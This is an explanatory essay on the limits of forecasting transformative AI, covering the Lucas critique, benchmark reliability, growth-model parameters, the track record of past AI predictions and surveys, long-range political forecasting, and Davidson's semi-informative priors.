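An economic relationship can break down when people start to rely on it. In the data available in the 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that governments could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. In the 1970s, both rose. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists cannot use past relationships to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

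A simple model shows how this happens:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose unemployment is 5% and everyone expects inflation of 2%. If the government lets inflation rise to 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. Once workers and firms expect 4% inflation and set wages accordingly, unemployment returns to 5%. An economist who fitted a line to the earlier data would have predicted that unemployment would stay at 4%.

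Forecasters of AI have the same difficulty with policies that limit compute. Their data come from years in which companies could train models as large as investors would pay for. If a government capped training compute, companies would probably move researchers to more efficient algorithms and use more compute to run their models. A forecaster who applied the old relationship would then overestimate how much the cap would delay AI. The forecaster could also underestimate the delay, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

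Measurements can become unreliable for a similar reason. If companies train models to do well on a well-known test, scores may rise faster than ability. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to just over 7 hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is very good at the optimisation problems among them. Someone who sees only the published horizon can't tell which explanation is right.

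Lucas proposed building models from things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This has worked only partly. In 2007, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let some of these supposedly fixed quantities vary in a standard model of the US economy and found that several had drifted over time. For example, how often firms changed their prices appeared to depend on inflation.

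### Whether a stable rule would be enough

Modellers of AI hope to find rules that stay the same while growth rates change, just as the laws of physics stay the same while a space probe's speed changes. The AI Futures Project uses the same formulas before and after AI takes over coding. In its model, growth in compute can slow down and AI can speed up research. Time horizons can also grow ever faster, because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length. If the formulas are right, the model can forecast progress even as these rates change.

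This reply is correct in principle, and it meets the weaker version of Popper's stationarity condition. The difficulty is that modellers have to find the rule using data from before the largest changes. For example, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that shoots to infinity. It did not fit an S-shaped curve, because the early part of one looks exponential. On such a curve, the growth rate is

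growth rate = r × (1 − x / K)

where x is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the rate far below the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 times the present level, growth is 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the present level, growth is 0.01% slower. Nobody could detect that difference in horizons that may be wrong by a factor of two, yet one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other.

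The rule for research is just as hard to find. In Tom Davidson's model, fully automated research speeds up if the exponent on research effort (λ) is larger than the one for ideas getting harder to find (β). In the past, research effort (R) and software efficiency (S) have both grown fairly steadily. For the growth rate of S to stay constant while R grows, the two effects have to cancel out, so

λ / β = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

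(using continuous growth rates, the logarithms of the yearly multiples). Suppose research effort grew 2.5x a year. The range of estimates for algorithms then gives quite different answers:

| Compute needed for the same result halves every | λ / β | Progress once AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.65 | Slows down |
| 8 months | 1.13 | Speeds up |
| 5 months | 1.82 | Speeds up |

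Even an exact ratio would not determine how quickly progress speeds up. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.5 have the same ratio as 1.2 and 1.0, so both pairs fit the same steady history. But each doubling of software efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before with the smaller pair, and about 13% less with the larger. Researchers can tell the pairs apart only with data from a period when research effort changed abruptly while other things stayed the same.

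The AI Futures Model did not predict the speed-up at Anthropic. This shows that careful modellers can propose a plausible stable rule and be badly wrong within three months, although a correct one may still exist.

Better measurements would help, and METR has proposed one called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human researcher and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, whereas the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would show how AI's contribution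 to one kind of research changes. But because the contest has a fixed goal and an exact score, the results would be weak evidence about AI's contribution to choosing research directions.

AI companies could collect more useful data. Sarma and colleagues want them to track how much AI speeds up their research in a standard form, and want outside monitors to look for sudden changes as well as extrapolating trends. They acknowledge that a company may not want to publish such figures while its rivals keep theirs secret.

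Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one. At the end of each wait, it could give the new model to randomly chosen research teams first and compare their progress with that of teams still using the older one. Teams share code and ideas, which would blur the difference, and a single comparison would measure only one model's effect. But a series of comparisons would show how the effect changes with capability, a relationship that anyone modeling AI-driven research currently has to assume.

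## Recurrence: what repeats often enough for forecasts to be scored

AI companies release new models every few months, researchers test each one on many benchmarks, and investors see the companies' revenue at least once a year. People who forecast releases, benchmark scores or revenue soon learn how accurate they are. Transformative AI has never arrived, so nobody has a record of forecasting its arrival. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known results among the field's main weaknesses.

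Success in forecasting frequent questions supports a date for transformative AI only if people who believe in different dates would have answered those questions differently. Suppose Carla expects transformative AI by 2032 and Dev expects it around 2060. Carla gives a 90% chance that next year's best model will pass a certain test, and Dev gives 80%. If the model passes, that result was only 1.125 times as likely on Carla's view as on Dev's. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now favour Carla's by 53% to 47%. Ten such results in total would raise her share to about 76% if they were independent, but they rarely are, because one good model does well on many tests at once.

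Real forecasters seem to be in a similar position, judging by Epoch AI's comparison of people who forecast early dates with people who forecast late ones. A question on which Carla said 60% and Dev said 5% would be much more useful. If the event happened, that one result would favour Carla by a factor of 12, compared with about 3 for the ten tests together.

### Past dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 AI predictions published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of those, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made 33. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range.

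By 2012, 15 of the dates had passed without human-level AI. This is weak evidence that forecasters are too optimistic, because a date can't be shown to be too late until human-level AI exists.

More worryingly, about a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 failed predictions followed much the same pattern. If people say "about twenty years" whenever someone asks, their dates contain little information about AI. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering weak evidence of such a habit. They also tested a popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

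Karnofsky disagrees with the common argument that these failures are a reason to dismiss new forecasts. He cites a review of the history of AI, which found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility. On this account, the record is less damning because forecasters were badly wrong in one period rather than repeatedly over sixty years.

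Research on expertise has found that experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the arrival of human-level AI has neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts that do provide feedback, as compute modellers have since done. Armstrong and Sotala think people can predict the results of steady work, such as a video game's release date, fairly well, but like Popper they doubt that anyone can predict a new insight.

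### Milestones that have come due

AI Impacts' surveys allow a better test, because they also ask about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 of them. Alexander checked these forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, and found that the median forecast was too early for six milestones and too late for six. The researchers had said that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. The only milestone outside their 90% range was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would have done by then.

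AI Impacts put the same questions to a new panel in the summer of 2022. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones before this panel's median dates and none after them. The panel had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

This result was bound to be lopsided, because the panel's earliest median date for any milestone was 2024 and so none could be overdue in 2023. Three of the nine milestones had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the panel expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five of the other six within three months. The panel had expected those five to take between four and ten years, so its forecasts were poor even allowing for when the check was made.

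The tallies are also rough. Alexander treats two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model of a scene from video, as achieved when he grades the 2016 panel but not when he grades the 2022 panel. Counting them as achieved both times would raise the number of milestones on which the 2022 panel was too slow from nine to eleven, while counting them neither time would lower the 2016 panel's number from six to four.

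He explains the difference between the panels by the fact that both put the milestones a similar number of years away. Researchers said about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones and about fifty for hard ones, whichever year they were asked. Someone who always answers "in seven years" will be right about an event in 2023 if asked in 2016, but six years too late if asked in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, halfway between staying the same and moving the full six years. The 2016 panel may therefore have been lucky, and nobody could have known this without the repeat survey.

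However, the predicted wait until machines beat people at every task has shrunk in every round, so fixed distances don't explain everything. The 2022 panel also moved its date for AI proving publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Researchers revise their forecasts of distant milestones, but usually before anyone can score the original ones.

Experienced forecasters have done better than guesswork on AI, but not as well as on other subjects. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus forecasts beat Laplace's rule by an average of 1.25 points across all the questions and 0.88 points on those about AI. The margin may be smaller on AI because those questions were harder.

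Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In its 2022 tournament, they forecast AI's mid-2025 scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading tests, as well as the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did better than they expected on all four. Experts had assigned the actual results probabilities of about 9% to 44%, and superforecasters about 2% to 20%. The institute has since found that the median expert on its standing panel is also underestimating benchmark progress.

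Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but they have also overestimated its usefulness. Experts expected AI to speed up the programmers in METR's first trial, for example, but it slowed them down. Correcting a forecast of transformative AI for the benchmark errors would move the date earlier, while correcting it for the error about usefulness would move it later.

### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

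The AI Futures Project measures how far the real world has advanced along the timeline of *AI 2027*. If AI takes 16 months to reach a level it reaches in 12 months in the story, the pace is 75%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65%. In August, with Halstead, they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

The February and August figures cover different predictions, so this increase does not show that AI progress sped up between those months. The August grading no longer includes old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. It also excludes the computing power of the largest Chinese AI company because there was too little data.

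The authors wrote the scenario, chose the measures and graded the results themselves, though they have reported unfavorable results. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which they count as a miss. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey they were using. They wondered whether they should have chosen another measure, and one of them later suggested leaving the category out because public attention does not make AI improve faster. The argument is reasonable, but he made it after seeing the result, and leaving the category out would have raised the measured pace. An outside grader using a list of measures fixed in April 2025 would have avoided this problem.

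Because all the predictions come from one story, their errors are probably related. If companies had built data centres more slowly than in the story, AI would probably have lagged on benchmarks, coding and revenue too. Grading thirty such predictions is much less informative than grading thirty independent forecasts.

Kokotajlo used the pace to compute a date for the Automated Coder, and got mid-2027 at 75% and early 2028 at 60%. Those dates fit a milestone about 20 months into the story, counting from its publication in April 2025:

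months from April 2025 = 20 / pace

| Pace | Months | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33 | January 2028 |
| 65% | 31 | October 2027 |
| 75% | 27 | June 2027 |
| 90% | 22 | February 2027 |

He gave this method little weight, bringing his own forecast forward by only one month because of it.

The formula assumes that progress follows the same curve as in the story, but at a uniformly slower rate. The measured pace is not enough to test this, because a late start and slow progress can produce the same number. Suppose the gain from AI coding tools in the story doubles every eight months, from 20% in April 2025 to 80% sixteen months later. If the real gain after sixteen months is 40%, AI has reached the story's eighth month, so the pace is 50%. But if the real gain in April 2025 was only 10%, it has since doubled twice, as fast as in the story, and AI would stay eight months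 behind rather than fall further behind.

Something like this happened when the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers at the start of the story, which is part of the reason coding uplift has the slowest measured pace. The record also covers only the early part of the story, before AI does most of the research. Success so far is evidence that the forecasters understood how coding tools would develop, but much weaker evidence about a period in which AI improves itself.

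### Forecasts of world politics 25 years ahead

Few people have scored forecasts that span decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. It examines old forecasts instead, but many were too vague to score, and for others the necessary data were secret, unreliable or missing.

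A small study that began in 1988 avoids most of these problems. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of secessions and border changes over the same periods. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

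| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42 | 40 |
| Share that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Direction of error | Probabilities too high | Probabilities too low, clearly so only at 5 years |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Lower scores are better, so specialists beat the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The nuclear specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the same probability, even though that rule used the true share of countries that acquired nuclear weapons, which nobody could have known in advance. Errors grew with time on both subjects, about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that some long-range forecasting is possible, but warn that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

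The study also shows that a large number of forecasts can cover only a few cases. The participants gave more than 6,000 probabilities, but only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The specialists could still compare about twenty countries, some of which had started or abandoned weapons programmes, whereas someone forecasting transformative AI has no such list.

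The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is a closer parallel to transformative AI because nobody had seen one between two nuclear powers. Specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with the specialists averaging a worse Brier score on these questions (0.85) than the others (0.73).

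Forecasters of transformative AI face the same difficulty. Until it arrives, whoever gives the lowest probability scores best on every question that comes due. A sceptic could lead the rankings for twenty years and then turn out to be the most wrong. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using a logarithmic score for disasters, because it heavily penalises people for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. This would make sceptics more careful about saying 0.1% when they believe 2%, but it would not reveal any sooner which forecasters were right.

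### Borrowing cases from other technologies

A forecaster with no past arrivals of AGI to count can count similar events instead. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this in the report behind the 8% chance by 2036 that Karnofsky cites. He treats each year of AI research as an attempt that might succeed, with a chance that nobody knows. If p is the chance of success in the first year, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is

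1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/300, the chance starts at 1 in 300 and falls to 1 in 370 after 70 failures. Failure makes little difference here, because someone who expected the project to take centuries should not be surprised by 70 years without success. The chance of success within the next k years is

k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

AI research began in 1956, so 70 years had passed without AGI by the start of 2026. The chance of AGI in the following ten years is therefore 10 / (300 + 70 + 9), or about 2.6%. The same formula gives 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%, for the sixteen years from 2020, which matches Davidson's published figure.

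The result depends mostly on p, which depends on what AGI is assumed to resemble. Davidson considered four reference classes, or groups of past or present projects. The last column shows the result of applying his values to the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of research fields, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
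| The same, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Major technologies that researchers are trying to build now | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Ambitious goals of research fields, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, and both come from the class that Davidson considers most relevant. He lists 11 ambitious goals that researchers achieved, in a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, so he had to guess how much to lower the estimate. He has the best data on mathematical conjectures, which he thinks resemble AGI least. For technologies that transformed society, he assumes only two past cases. The better a comparison fits AGI, the less good data he has, so he chose p largely by judgement.

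The forecast also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each year is one attempt, the ten-year chance cannot exceed 12.5%, even for someone who was certain of success in 1956, because 70 failures outweigh any starting belief. But research effort has grown so fast that the next decade could contain a large share of all the work ever done on AI. Davidson's central starting values give a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counts years, 8% when he counts researchers' work and 15% when he counts computing power. His overall estimate of 8% averages these methods, using weights he chose by intuition, and includes a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible.

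A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, and called the method useless. AI research is certainly not a series of yearly random draws, but Davidson writes in his report that the method does not require it to be. He tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the first years, but after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of those his method gave.

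A more serious limitation is that the method ignores what AI can do. It would produce the same forecast in 2026 whether the best AI could barely add or could write most of a company's software. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about AI's abilities, and Karnofsky uses the result only as a starting point for judging how strong the other evidence has to be.

To raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI is coming in that period as if it is not. If p is 1/50, the evidence must be 12 times as likely, and if p is 1/3,000, it must be 307 times as likely. Tests like the one Carla and Dev predicted would not be enough, because reaching a factor of 37 would take 31 independent successes in a row. Evidence that AI is taking over AI research could be much stronger, but nobody has past cases from which to measure its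 strength.

Researchers could at least test Davidson's method on other subjects. If they applied it with p = 1/300 to 50 research goals that had each gone unmet for 70 years, they should expect one or two successes in the following decade. Ten successes would show that the method's probabilities are too low for such goals. Researchers would still have to judge whether AGI is typical of the group.
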